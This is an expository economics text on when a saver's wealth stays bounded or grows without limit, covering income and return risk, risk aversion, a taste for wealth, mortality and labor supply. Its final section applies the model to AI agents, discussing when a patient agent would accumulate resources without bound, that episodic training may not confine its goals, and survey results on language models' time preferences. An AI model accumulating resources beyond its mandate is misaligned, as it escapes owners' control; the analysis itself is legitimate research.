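At βR = 1 this equals the second-order approximation for her utility function, so the approximation is exact. Here the precautionary term doesn't shrink as she gets richer, because she dislikes a given gamble just as much at any wealth. Her consumption therefore rises by a constant amount each year. With α = 2 and s = 0.0077, it takes about 16,900 years to rise from one to two, which is of the same order as the result for power utility.

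For this saver, growth is linear even when βR is above one. With βR at 1.03, her spending rises each year by about 1.5% of average income, without compounding. The doubling times above therefore depend on power utility as well as on patience and the return.

### Close to the boundary

At βR = 1, temporary income shocks of 20% raise expected consumption growth by 0.009% a year when the saver spends her average income. With γ = 2, raising βR from 1 to 1.0002 increases growth by about the same amount. A rich saver's wealth doubles about every 1,400 years at βR = 1.001, and at 0.999 it halves about as slowly until it nears her target.

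Over 50 years, a rich saver's spending rises by 2.5% in one case and falls by 2.5% in the other. The two savers belong to opposite classes under the theorems, but an observer would struggle to tell them apart within a lifetime. The difference becomes visible only when βR is well above one. After a century, the saver with certain pay and β = 0.99 has wealth worth 87 years of pay. With βR exactly one and temporary shocks of 20%, a saver who began with nothing has wealth worth roughly two years of pay.

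## What changes when the return on wealth is uncertain?

If the return is constant and income does not grow, comparing βR with 1 is usually enough to determine whether wealth diverges. If the return changes from year to year, there is more than one way to average βR, and one average can be above 1 while another is below it.

Suppose that wealth either grows by 25% or shrinks by 15% each year, with equal chances, and that β is 0.96. The mean return is 1.05, so β times the mean return is 1.008. The average of log(βR) is

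½ · log(0.96 × 1.25) + ½ · log(0.96 × 0.85) = −0.0105

The first number suggests that wealth diverges and the second that it does not.

The two averages measure different things. If one unit is invested for 100 years and its value is discounted by β each year, the mean discounted value over all histories is 1.008¹⁰⁰, or about 2.2. The median is 0.35, and the discounted value ends up below one in 69% of histories. As with large lasting income shocks, a few histories pull up the mean, while the average logarithm describes a typical one.

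The logarithm of the first number exceeds the second by about half the variance of the log return. In the example, this difference is 1.8 percentage points a year. *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk* (Ma, Stachurski and Toda, 2018) cites Norwegian tax records in which people's average returns have a standard deviation of 14% on financial assets and 8% on net worth. Yearly risk of that size would make the difference about 1 percentage point for financial assets and 0.3 for net worth. These standard deviations describe lasting differences between people, so they are only a rough guide to the risk one person faces from year to year.

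### When the average logarithm is zero or more

Chamberlain and Wilson assume that the statistical behaviour of returns does not change over time and that a single long history is enough to reveal it. Under these assumptions, a saver's consumption goes to infinity with probability one if the average of log(βR) is above zero and she is sure to receive some income at some time.

The proof follows the supermartingale argument for a constant return, with (βR)^t replaced by the product of each year's βR to date. By the law of large numbers, this product grows without bound if the average of log(βR) is positive, so the marginal value of wealth must go to zero. If returns of 1.25 and 0.85 are equally likely, the theorem covers every β above 0.970.

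If the logarithm of βR averages exactly zero, the cumulative product of βR has no upward or downward trend. Chamberlain and Wilson then require that returns vary enough and that their dependence on the past fades fast enough. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the product behaves like a random walk without drift, which eventually passes every level. When the product is very high, the marginal value of wealth must be very low and consumption very high. Consumption therefore has no upper bound, even if income is certain. If the return were constant and βR equal to one, a saver with certain income would settle at a finite level of consumption.

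Consumption need not stay high under this second theorem. With log utility, a very rich saver keeps the share β of her wealth each year, so the logarithm of her wealth is close to a random walk without drift. Her wealth reaches ever higher peaks but keeps falling back to low levels between them.

Chamberlain and Wilson also allow the saver to choose among several risky assets. Her consumption goes to infinity if the product of βR grows without bound for at least one portfolio without short sales. She need not hold that portfolio, because her first-order condition must hold for its return as long as she could put an extra unit into it.

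Diversification can therefore determine whether consumption diverges. Suppose several assets each return 1.25 or 0.85 with equal probability, independently of one another, and the saver can rebalance every year. The mean return is 1.05 however many assets the saver holds, but at β = 0.96 the average of log(βR) is −0.0105 for one asset, −0.0013 for an equal mix of two and +0.0018 for an equal mix of three. With three such assets available, the saver's consumption diverges, even though the average is negative for each asset alone.

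### When the mean is below one

Ma and colleagues use the mean instead of the average logarithm. In their 2019 paper, they prove that a unique best plan exists under three conditions:

- The expected product of discount factors over n years shrinks as n grows.
- The expected product of βR over n years also shrinks.
- Income has a finite mean, and the expected marginal utility of consuming it is finite.

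If the discount factor β is constant, the first condition is β < 1. If returns are also independent from year to year, the second condition is β · E[R] < 1, which in the example requires β below 0.952. The theorem also covers discount factors that vary and even exceed one in some years.

The second condition refers to many years because good returns may follow good returns. If each year's return in the example has a 70% chance of repeating itself, the expected product of returns grows by 7.4% a year in the long run instead of 5%, because long streaks of good years become more common. The limit on β falls from 0.952 to 0.931. The average logarithm doesn't change, so the divergence theorem still requires β above 0.970, and the range that neither theorem covers widens.

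A best plan doesn't guarantee that wealth settles down. For that, Ma and colleagues need an upper bound s on the share of wealth that the saver keeps. With power utility, constant β and independent returns, this bound is

s = (β · E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ)

If s and s · E[R] are both below one, wealth is expected to shrink when it is high, and at least one stable distribution of wealth exists.

Ma and colleagues add a condition on social mobility to show that every saver ends up in the same distribution. It requires a state of the world that can last several years and in which the saver may receive the lowest possible income. A long enough run of years in that state with the lowest income brings down even the richest saver's wealth.

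In the example with γ = 2, s · E[R] is below one only if β is below 0.918, but the proof that a best plan exists requires only that β be below 0.952.

### A stable distribution without a ceiling

When returns are risky, a saver's wealth can rise above any fixed level without diverging. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, prove this for savers with γ of at least one whose returns and incomes are independent from year to year and of each other.

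They show that the share of wealth the richest savers keep tends to s, the upper bound above. With a constant return, s is (βR)^(1/γ)/R. A very rich saver's wealth is therefore multiplied by roughly s · R each year, since income is tiny by comparison. Their main conditions are that s and s · E[R] are below one and that βR is sometimes above one. The highest income must also be large enough for a saver without wealth to save part of it, so that nobody is stuck at zero wealth.

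With β = 0.90, γ = 2 and the returns in the example, the share kept is 0.943. A rich saver's wealth is multiplied by 1.179 in a good year and by 0.802 in a bad one. These average 0.990, so her wealth shrinks by 1% a year on average. But over ten years, one saver in 1,024 has only good years, and her wealth rises to more than five times its starting level.

The size of the upper tail follows from the same multiplication. Suppose the distribution has a Pareto tail, with the share of savers above a high level w proportional to w^(−α). Savers who are above w next year had more than w/(s · R) this year, so next year's share is this year's share times E[(s · R)^α]. For the distribution to stay the same,

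E[(s · R)^α] = 1

In this case α is about 1.54. Benhabib and colleagues prove that the tail is at least as heavy as a Pareto tail of this form, and Ma and colleagues extend the result to returns that depend on past returns.

If all savers discount the future at the same constant rate and income has a thin tail, the distribution of wealth can have a heavy tail only if returns are risky. Ma and colleagues cite a theorem by Stachurski and Toda that establishes this. As Benhabib and colleagues point out, the precautionary motive fades at high wealth, so with a constant return and βR below one, only income can make someone very rich.

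### When the richest savers stop spending

Unlike income risk, return risk grows in proportion to wealth, so it matters as much to a saver with a billion as to one with a million. For γ above one, return risk makes savers save more at every level of wealth.

The term E[R^(1−γ)] measures this effect. At γ = 4, a return of 0.85 contributes 0.85⁻³, or 1.63, and a return of 1.25 contributes 1.25⁻³, or 0.51. These contributions average 1.07, while a certain return of 1.05, the mean of the two returns, would give only 0.86. Bad years count most because the saver is poorer then, and each unit she kept is worth more to her.

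Ma and Toda show that if β · E[R^(1−γ)] is one or more, the share of wealth that the richest savers spend tends to zero. This product is 1.027 at β = 0.96 and γ = 4. When returns depend on the past, they replace it with the long-run growth factor of the expected product of β and R^(1−γ) across periods. The condition doesn't depend on income risk. Under the same condition, a saver who lives on wealth alone has no best plan, but a saver who also has income does.

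Ma and Toda prove that this can happen only if γ is above one. A constant return must also be below one, as it is for the saver whose cash loses value. If the saver can lose capital several years in a row, a high enough γ is sufficient.

They then use American data to check whether the case is plausible. Workers in their model earn a safe return, while entrepreneurs hold 64% of their wealth in assets as risky as the stock market was from 1947 to 2018. If savers discount the future at 4% a year, their spending share tends to zero as wealth grows once γ is above about 3. At γ = 4, the share is still falling when wealth is ten billion times a worker's monthly pay.

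Ma and Toda prove that in a stationary economy with constant β, R and γ, the richest savers must have a negative saving rate, contrary to the evidence. Risky returns can resolve this conflict, but the entrepreneurs in the model hold 64% of their wealth in risky assets whatever their γ. If they could choose, those with γ = 4 would probably hold less than those with γ = 2, which would weaken the effect of risky returns.

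Ma, Song and Toda (2025), in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, call the earlier conditions restrictive and reach the same result by instead letting the saver's risk aversion change at random over time. If there is any chance that she will be less risk averse next year, the share of wealth she spends tends to zero as she gets richer, whatever the risks to her income and return.

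Suppose a saver's relative risk aversion, γ, is 3 this year and has a 1% chance of being 2 next year, and she spends 400 in both years. Her marginal utility is 400⁻³ this year and 400⁻² next year if γ falls. Even after multiplying by the 1% chance, next year's marginal utility is four times this year's, so she should spend less now. If she spent 4,000 in both years, it would be forty times this year's, so the incentive to save grows with wealth. If γ is certain to rise next year, the share of wealth she spends now tends to one as her wealth grows.

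It is hard to judge how rich a saver must be before this matters, because the comparison between the saver's more and less risk-averse selves depends on the unit of consumption. Spending of 400 in one unit is 0.4 in another. A model with changing risk aversion therefore has to fix a level of consumption at which both selves value an extra unit equally, and the size of the effect depends on the level chosen.

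### Deciding the example

None of these theorems shows whether wealth grows without bound in the original example, where β = 0.96. Chamberlain and Wilson's divergence theorems don't apply because the average of log(βR) is negative, at −0.0105. The theorems of Ma and colleagues don't apply because β times the mean return is 1.008, which exceeds 1, and Benhabib and colleagues' conditions fail for the same reason. With these returns, the theorems don't settle the question for any β between 0.952 and 0.970.

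The first-order condition shows that the saver's wealth has no ceiling. If it had one, she couldn't be richer the year after she reached it, so she wouldn't spend more that year. Her marginal utility would be at least as high as the year before, and the expected gain from saving one more unit at the ceiling would be at least 1.008 times the utility lost by not spending it. She would therefore save more and exceed the ceiling. This argument works for any utility function with diminishing marginal utility.

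Whether her wealth diverges depends on its typical growth when it is very high. With power utility, wealth is then multiplied by s · R each year, so its average log growth is log s + E[log R]. Using the formula for s, this is approximately

(1/γ) · (E[log(βR)] + (γ − 1)² · σ²/2)

where σ² is the variance of the log return. The formula is exact if returns are lognormal.

The first term in the bracket is Chamberlain and Wilson's test. The second term is never negative, so a positive average of log(βR) makes a rich saver's wealth grow whatever her risk aversion. The second term is zero only with log utility (γ = 1), and then the sign of the average logarithm alone determines whether her wealth grows. At γ = 2, the bracket equals the logarithm of β times the mean return, so the mean return matters instead of the average logarithm. The table gives exact values for the example.

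| γ | Share of wealth that the richest savers keep | Average log growth of their wealth | What happens to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.7% | +0.7% | Diverges |
| 1 | 96.0% | −1.1% | Settles into a stable distribution |
| 1.5 | 96.6% | −0.4% | Settles into a stable distribution |
| 2 | 97.4% | +0.4% | Diverges |
| 3 | 99.0% | +2.1% | Diverges |
| 4 | Tends to 100% | +3.0% | Diverges |

Wealth therefore settles down if γ is between about 0.25 and 1.75 and diverges outside that range. A saver with very low γ postpones spending to earn the mean return, while one with high γ saves more because she fears bad returns.

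In the stable cases, the saver keeps at most the share s at every level of wealth, so her wealth next year is at most s · R times her wealth now, plus her income. Kesten studied such processes in 1973. If income is bounded, they converge to a stable distribution whenever the average of log(s · R) is negative, even if the mean of s · R is above one. At γ = 1, the equation for the tail gives an exponent α of about 0.57. Because α is below one, average wealth is infinite, although the distribution is stable.

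The same calculation gives limits on β for other values of γ.

| γ | Stable distribution with finite average wealth if β is below | Wealth diverges if β is above | Richest savers' spending share tends to zero if β is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.970 | – |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.952 | – |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.769 | 0.828 | 0.934 |

Between the first two limits, the wealth distribution is stable but its mean is infinite. When γ is above 2, wealth can diverge even if β times the mean return is below one. For a saver with γ = 4 and β = 0.90, for example, that product is 0.945. An optimal plan exists for her, but her wealth diverges under it. If she earned a riskless 5% and her income fluctuated around a fixed average, her wealth would have a ceiling.

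These results go beyond the published theorems of Benhabib and colleagues and of Ma and Toda, which derive the richest savers' share under conditions that keep β times the mean return below one. The reason for the limit doesn't depend on that restriction, because a saver with enormous wealth behaves almost like one with no income, whose plan we can solve exactly.

The calculation doesn't determine what happens when average log growth is exactly zero, as it is at γ of about 1.75 in the example. The outcome then depends on how quickly the saver's spending share approaches its limit as she gets richer. For utility functions without constant relative risk aversion, the only established result when β is between 0.952 and 0.970 is that wealth has no ceiling.

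## Which other features of a saver remove or restore the limit?

If the return is constant and income fluctuates around a fixed average, a saver with power utility has a ceiling on her wealth whenever βR is below one. Savers with other preferences can accumulate without limit even when βR is below one. Some savers stop accumulating even when βR is one or more, because they face a risk of death, have no use for more money, or give up working.

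### Risk aversion at high consumption

Schechtman and Escudero studied a consumer whose yearly incomes are independent draws and whose βR is below one. They showed that as her lifetime gets longer, her best plan approaches a best plan for an infinite lifetime. They also gave an example in which her savings go to infinity with probability one. Chamberlain and Wilson describe this outcome as convergence to "bliss", where marginal utility is zero.

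Exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion α, shows how this can happen. Suppose R = 1.04 and β = 0.96, so βR = 0.9984, and a coin toss decides each year whether the saver earns $50,000 or $150,000. Far from the borrowing limit, a good or bad year moves her spending by about $1,920, which is 3.85% of the $50,000 difference between that year's income and her average income.

At any level of wealth, impatience lowers her expected spending by 0.0016/α a year, measured in average incomes, and precaution raises it by α · 0.0192²/2. Precaution is stronger if α is above about 2.9, and her spending and wealth then drift upwards forever. The table gives the expected change in yearly spending from each force, for such a saver and for one with power utility.

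| Yearly spending | Impatience, exponential utility, α = 4 | Precaution, exponential utility, α = 4 | Impatience, power utility, γ = 4 | Precaution, power utility, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −$40 | +$74 | −$40 | +$92 |
| $1 million | −$40 | +$74 | −$400 | +$9 |
| $10 million | −$40 | +$74 | −$4,000 | +$1 |

Impatience makes the saver with power utility want to cut her spending by a fixed percentage a year, so the cut in dollars is larger when she spends more. It balances the precautionary motive at a yearly spending of about $152,000. With exponential utility the two never balance, but spending rises by only $34 a year, so it needs about 3,000 years to rise by $100,000.

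The exponential saver's preferences are odd at high wealth. Her relative risk aversion is 4 when she spends $100,000 a year and 400 when she spends $10 million. Even when she spends $10 million, she would turn down a coin toss that might reduce that year's spending by $18,000, however large the prize for winning.

Schechtman and Escudero (1977) showed that wealth has a ceiling if relative risk aversion settles at a constant as consumption rises, provided that income is independent from year to year and has a maximum. Later economists found weaker conditions, which Stachurski and Toda (2018) list in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*. Aiyagari showed in 1993 that relative risk aversion only has to stay below some limit. Açıkgöz (2018) allowed income to depend on the previous year's income and required only that absolute risk aversion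 fall to zero as the saver gets richer.

Açıkgöz's condition, that absolute risk aversion goes to zero as consumption grows, is weaker than Aiyagari's, that relative risk aversion is bounded. If relative risk aversion never exceeds 5, absolute risk aversion is at most 5/C, which goes to zero. But a saver whose absolute risk aversion is 1/√C has a relative risk aversion of √C, which grows without bound, and her wealth is still bounded under Açıkgöz's condition. Exponential utility meets neither condition because its absolute risk aversion is constant.

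A limit on relative risk aversion is enough to bound wealth because a very rich saver's impatience then affects her spending more than the difference between a good and a bad income year does. If relative risk aversion is at most 4 and βR is 0.9984, someone who spends $10 million a year cuts her spending by at least $4,000 when the next year's income is bad. When it is good, she spends only about $3,900 more than she would in the bad year, so her spending and wealth fall whatever she earns.

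Stachurski and Toda also allowed income to have no upper bound. They proved that if relative risk aversion approaches a limit as consumption rises, a sufficiently rich saver with βR below one always spends more than the return on her wealth. Her resources next year are then at most a fixed fraction of her current resources, plus next year's income. The effect of old income shocks therefore fades, and if income has a heavy upper tail, the upper tail of wealth is no heavier.

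### A taste for owning wealth

So far, wealth has been useful only for what it will buy later. Some economists assume that people also enjoy owning it, which they call the spirit of capitalism, after Max Weber. A wish to leave a bequest takes the same mathematical form. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth*, add to each year's utility of consumption a power function of the saver's resources M, with its own relative risk aversion η and a weight θ. Unless she is at the borrowing limit, her first-order condition becomes

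C^(−γ) = βR · E[C′^(−γ) + θ · M′^(−η)]

An extra unit saved pays for more spending next year and also makes her richer next year, which she values for its own sake.

A saver's behavior at high wealth depends on whether an extra unit of consumption or an extra unit of wealth loses value faster. Suppose γ is 2 and η is 1. If consumption and wealth both rise tenfold, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls to a hundredth of what it was, while the value of an extra unit of wealth falls only to a tenth. Holding wealth therefore becomes more attractive relative to spending it as she gets richer.

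Ma and Toda assume that βR is below one, or a generalised form of this if returns and discount factors vary. They then derive the share of resources that the richest savers spend:

- If η is below γ, the share tends to zero, whatever the other parameters are.
- If η equals γ and the saver is return impatient, the share tends to a positive number, which is lower than it would be without the taste for wealth.
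- If η is above γ and she is return impatient, the share tends to the same number as without the taste for wealth. This case also needs income to have a positive minimum.

Their theorems about spending also show whether wealth has a limit. At R = 1.04, a saver with no income can spend 3.85% of her resources a year and keep them constant. If η is below γ, the share she spends falls below 3.85% once her resources are large enough, and it stays below at all higher levels. From that point on, her resources rise every year even if she earns nothing, and their growth rate approaches the 4% return. This happens even though βR is below one.

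Her spending still rises with her resources M, but Ma and Toda prove that it grows no faster than M^(η/γ). With η = 1 and γ = 2, a hundredfold rise in resources raises spending at most about tenfold.

A saver who starts with little may never reach that level. The next table uses γ = 2, η = 1, β = 0.96 and R = 1.04, with a riskless income of one unit a year. Its values come from setting consumption and resources constant in the first-order condition. A weight θ of 0.01 means that, when resources and spending both equal a year's income, owning an extra dollar is worth 1% as much as spending it.

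| Weight on wealth (θ) | Where resources settle for a saver who starts with little | Level above which resources grow forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no savings) | None |
| 0.001 | 1 (no savings) | 1,030 |
| 0.005 | 3.8 | 163 |
| 0.010 | 14 | 44 |
| 0.011 | Nowhere | Any |

When θ is 0.005, a saver who inherits 100 years of income spends her wealth down to 3.8 years of income, while one with the same tastes and income who inherits 200 years' worth accumulates wealth without limit. If income were random, a long run of good years could carry a poorer saver over the wealth threshold between these two outcomes, and once far enough above it she would never fall back. Raising θ to just above 0.0108 removes the threshold, so every saver accumulates without limit. Such a small weight is enough to offset impatience because βR is only slightly below one.

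When η equals γ, the tastes for consumption and wealth weaken at the same rate, so the outcome depends on θ even at the highest wealth. With γ = 2 and the same β and R, wealth grows without limit if θ is above about 1.08. Below that, wealth has a ceiling as long as income has a highest value. This threshold is a hundred times larger than with η = 1. When η is above γ, the taste for wealth eventually stops mattering, so the richest savers again spend more than their return and wealth has a ceiling.

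A taste for wealth can't put a limit on a patient saver's wealth. It only adds to the right-hand side of the first-order condition, so u′(C) ≥ βR · E[u′(C′)] still holds. If βR is above one, marginal utility then goes to zero by the usual convergence argument, and consumption goes to infinity.

Ma and Toda study this taste to explain why rich households save a larger share of their income. Their 2020 explanation needed risky returns, and they report that other researchers have since found that its condition fails at plausible parameter values. The new explanation works with a safe return of any size.

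### The chance of death

A saver who may die before next year, and who doesn't care what happens to her money after she dies, gives next year less weight. If she survives each year with probability L, her effective discount factor is βL. With β = 1 and R = 1.04, βLR is below one if her yearly risk of death is above about 3.8%, so that she lives fewer than 26 more years on average. The table gives this threshold for other values.

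| β | Risk of death that brings βLR to one at R = 1.04 | The same at R = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 9.1% |

If her income fluctuates around a fixed average and her risk of death is above the threshold, her wealth has a ceiling while she is alive. The risk of death has this effect because she does not care what happens after she dies. If she valued her heirs' spending exactly as she values her own, she would discount the future by β alone.

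Annuities can also cancel it. Carroll and Shanker describe an arrangement due to Blanchard, in which the wealth of those who die goes to the survivors in proportion to the wealth that each survivor has. Because death is random, those who die are as rich on average as those who live, so each survivor's return rises from R to R/L. The product of discount factor and return is then

βL · (R/L) = βR

The annuity pays the saver a higher return if she survives, which offsets her smaller chance of being alive to spend the money. For example, with β = 1, R = 1.04 and a 4% annual risk of death, her effective discount factor is 0.96 and her return as a survivor is 8.33%. At γ = 2 her spending grows by 1.98% a year for as long as she lives, the same rate as if she were immortal. But with the annuity she spends more at high wealth, 5.9% of her resources a year compared with 1.9% for an immortal saver.

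Without annuities, someone has to receive the estates. Carroll and Shanker take the simplest case, in which the state taxes them at 100% and the money disappears from the economy. Since their savers have no wish to leave a bequest, the tax doesn't affect behaviour. Total wealth then keeps pace with total income if

L · (βR)^(1/γ) / G < 1

where β already includes the chance of death. This is growth impatience with an extra factor L, which makes it easier to satisfy. The wealth of a rich survivor grows by the absolute patience factor each year, but only a share L of those savers is left to hold it.

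The condition for finite total wealth can hold even when no single saver's wealth has a limit. Suppose that β is 1 before allowing for death, R = 1.04, γ = 2, income doesn't grow and 2% of people die each year. A rich survivor has an effective βR of 1.019, so her wealth grows by about 0.96% a year for as long as she lives. But the number of survivors in her generation falls by 2% a year, so the generation's wealth shrinks by about 1.1% a year. Because new savers start with nothing, total wealth across generations stays finite. With the other values unchanged, total wealth is finite if the death rate is above about 1.3%, but each survivor's wealth has a ceiling only if the rate is above about 3.8%.

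A few savers in such a population live long enough to become extremely rich, so the wealth distribution has a Pareto tail. With a 2% death rate and growth of 0.96%, its exponent is about 2.1. Stachurski and Toda give finite lives as one way a Pareto tail can arise without a heavy tail in income.

Carroll and Shanker note that death also keeps the variance of permanent income finite if the death rate is high enough relative to the size of permanent shocks. If each new saver starts with average permanent income, the condition is L · E[ψ²] < 1, where L is the probability of survival and ψ is the permanent shock. For lognormal shocks with a standard deviation of 10%, the death rate must exceed about 1%, and for 20%, about 4%.

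### Enough to spend

Chamberlain and Wilson's theorems assume that more consumption always adds utility. A saver is satiated if, at some finite level of consumption, extra consumption adds no utility.

Suppose a saver with βR of at least one earns 0.5 or 1.5 each year by coin toss and is satiated when she spends 5 a year. With R = 1.04, resources of 117.5 are enough to pay for that spending forever. After spending 5 she has 112.5 left, which grows to 117, and even the worst income brings her back to 117.5. Below that level, a run of bad years could force her to spend less than 5, so extra wealth still has some value. The marginal value of wealth goes to zero by the convergence argument, so she eventually reaches 117.5.

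This limits her consumption, but it doesn't by itself limit her wealth. In a good year she ends up with 118.5, which is more than she needs. If she keeps spending 5, the surplus grows at 4% a year without end unless she gives it away, wastes it or stops earning.

With satiation, even an impatient saver can reach the same point. A saver with quadratic utility, satiation at 5 and a βR of 0.9984 usually has low resources because she is impatient, but her impatience is so weak that a few hundred good years in a row would raise them to 117.5. She could then spend 5 every year for certain, and no other plan would be better. Over an infinite life, such a run eventually happens with probability one, though the expected wait is too long to matter in practice. Quadratic utility fails Açıkgöz's condition because absolute risk aversion rises without limit as consumption approaches satiation.

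### Working less

People who can choose how much they work may stop once they are rich. Marcet, Obiols-Homs and Weil (2007), in *Incomplete markets, labor supply and capital accumulation*, study a saver who values consumption and leisure. Each year she is either employed and chooses her hours, or unemployed and earns nothing. She can't insure against unemployment. They prove that if βR equals one, her wealth converges with probability one to a finite level, at which she stops working.

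An example shows how large that level is. Suppose her utility is 2√C + 2√l, where C is consumption measured in years of full-time pay and l is the share of her time spent on leisure. She chooses her hours so that an hour's pay is worth as much to her as an hour's leisure, which here means l = C. If she is employed and has no wealth, she works half the time and spends half of a full-time salary. As she gets richer, she spends more and works less, and she stops working when her spending reaches a full year's pay, because l is then 1. At a return of 4%, wealth of 25 years' full-time pay can support that spending forever.

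From then on, her income no longer depends on whether she could find work, so she has no risk left to save against. Since βR equals one, she wants to keep her consumption constant, which she can do by spending only her return. With fixed hours, the same saver would face the risk of unemployment forever, and her wealth would go to infinity. The wealth at which she stops working depends strongly on how much she likes leisure. If leisure had half the weight in her utility, she would keep working until she had 100 years' pay.

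Marcet and colleagues show that if savers are impatient (βR below one), those who start below this level never rise above it. Most stop accumulating well before they reach it. In simulated economies with a relative risk aversion of 5, people who insure themselves by saving work so many fewer hours that full insurance would double output.

The proof assumes that utility is a sum of one function of consumption and another of leisure, with the same power in both. Marcet and colleagues expected their results to hold for any utility function under which people want more of both consumption and leisure as they get richer. Zhu (2020) examined that more general case and found that, when βR equals one, the saver's wealth either goes to infinity with probability one or converges to a finite level with probability one. In the latter case, her working hours go to zero. As long as she keeps working, her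 income remains uncertain and she keeps adding to her wealth as a precaution.

Whether a saver's wealth has a limit can depend on how she feels about her last remaining hour of work. In Marcet and colleagues' model, she always gains something by giving up that hour, so she eventually does. Suppose instead that she doesn't mind the first few minutes of work each week, for instance because her disutility of work is proportional to the square of her hours. At any finite level of consumption she still wants to earn a little, so her hours never reach zero. By Zhu's result, her wealth must then go to infinity, although she works less and less.

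Giving up work doesn't stop accumulation if βR is above one, because wealth then grows even without risk.

If the savers make up a whole economy, the return falls as total savings grow, and in equilibrium βR must be below one. Otherwise, as Stachurski and Toda point out, each saver's consumption would outgrow what the economy can supply.

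## Would highly patient AI agents that earn returns fall outside the bounded case?

An AI agent is software that acts on its own to pursue a goal. If it keeps resources from one year to the next, earns a return on them and uses them up in pursuing the goal, it faces the same problem as the saver. The resources it uses up, such as money or computing time, take the place of consumption.

| Quantity | Counterpart for an AI agent |
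|---|---|
| β | The weight its goal gives to results a year from now, relative to results now |
| R | What it earns by investing money, renting out computing power or running more copies of itself |
| γ | How quickly extra spending on the goal loses value |
| G | Growth of the fees or budget it receives from others |
| Survival | The chance that it still controls the resources a year later |

If the agent manages money for a person or a company, the owner's β and γ should apply instead of the agent's. The agent's preferences matter only to the extent that it decides how much to keep.

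### Patience per step and per year

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. Researchers in this field often write the discount factor as γ, which economists use for risk aversion. They apply it once per step, and a step may be a single move in a game. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that almost all studies set the factor very close to one, and it uses 0.99 in an example.

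A discount factor of 0.99 per step can imply less patience than the β of 0.96 per year for Carroll's saver, depending on how long a step lasts. It is equivalent to 0.89 per year if a step lasts a month, 0.026 if it lasts a day, and practically zero if it lasts a minute. At a 4% annual return, βR reaches one only if each step lasts about three months.

An agent that takes one-minute steps needs a discount factor of about 0.99999992 per step to match a yearly β of 0.96. If faster hardware then let it take ten times as many steps a year with the same factor, its yearly β would fall to 0.66. An agent that discounts per step therefore becomes less patient in calendar time as it runs faster.

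*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of patience. In its experiments, two agents take turns making offers, and the prompt gives each a discount factor per round. A round takes seconds, so this factor measures how much an agent loses by prolonging the talks. The paper treats the rate at which the agent's owner discounts real time as a separate quantity.

### Rewards that stop with the episode

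Developers often divide training into episodes, such as one game or one assigned task, and add up the reward from each one. An agent whose only goal is this total gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends. It is like a saver who knows which year will be their last and keeps nothing beyond it.

Such an agent can be very patient within the episode without accumulating much. If the episode lasts a day and the return is 4% a year, untouched resources grow by about 0.01% before the end. Over a ten-year episode they would grow by 48%, or almost fourteenfold if the return were 30% a year. The length of the episode and the return limit how much the agent can accumulate, and βR matters little.

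Training an agent in episodes doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current episode. Training penalises an agent that also cares about what comes later if it gives up reward now for a later benefit. But if it never has the opportunity to do so in training, it behaves the same as an agent that cares only about the episode and receives the same reward.

### How patient are language models?

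Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, can answer the same questions psychologists use to study patience in people. Most studies offer the models a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. Several later studies found more patience.

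Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of d reduces the value of a sum to 1/(1 + kd) of its amount. A constant discount factor fitted poorly. Larger models followed the hyperbolic curve more closely, although the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent for a curve to be estimated.

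Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological test with 27 such choices. They estimated k, with delays measured in days, at 0.0016 for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The figure for people is 0.013. At these rates, a dollar due in a year is worth 63 cents to the models and 17 cents to people.

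Neither number is the β in the saving problem. Economic models usually give people a β of around 0.96, because 0.17 would make almost any saving for old age impossible to explain. Using money in the question is also a problem. An agent that can borrow and lend at 4% should prefer $1,050 in a year to $1,000 now, however impatient it is, because it can borrow against the later sum. Consistent answers would therefore reveal the interest rate it faces rather than its patience.

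Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic pattern as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. With k at 0.0016, delaying a reward by another year reduces its value by less than 4% once the reward is already about 24 years away, so at a 4% return an agent would plan to accumulate from then on. But when that time came, the agent would again discount the next few years steeply. Suppose it has log utility, lives on its wealth, looks a thousand years ahead and replans every year. It would then spend about 8.7% of its wealth annually, more than twice what it could spend at a 4% return without running its wealth down.

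It is also doubtful whether the answers come from stable preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later reward step by step to find the amount at which two of Alibaba's small Qwen models would switch to waiting. For the smaller model, the median k was 0.018, seven times the estimate from the standard test and above the human figure. When told to reason before answering, it switched on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 now over $620 in a week, and its written reasoning for refusing a smaller increase cited inflation. The researchers did not repeat this search with Claude or Gemini.

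In another test, they offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline for when the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose it every time, but one small Qwen model chose it only 24% of the time. The test measures whether a model takes account of a deadline, which it would need to do before its patience could matter.

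Other studies also found inconsistent answers:

- *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models clustered at the patient end, but four of them had an estimated discount factor above one, meaning that they valued a later sum more than the same sum sooner.
- Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, instructed 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two changed their choices strongly in the intended direction. Some gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and others scattered their answers to the same question.
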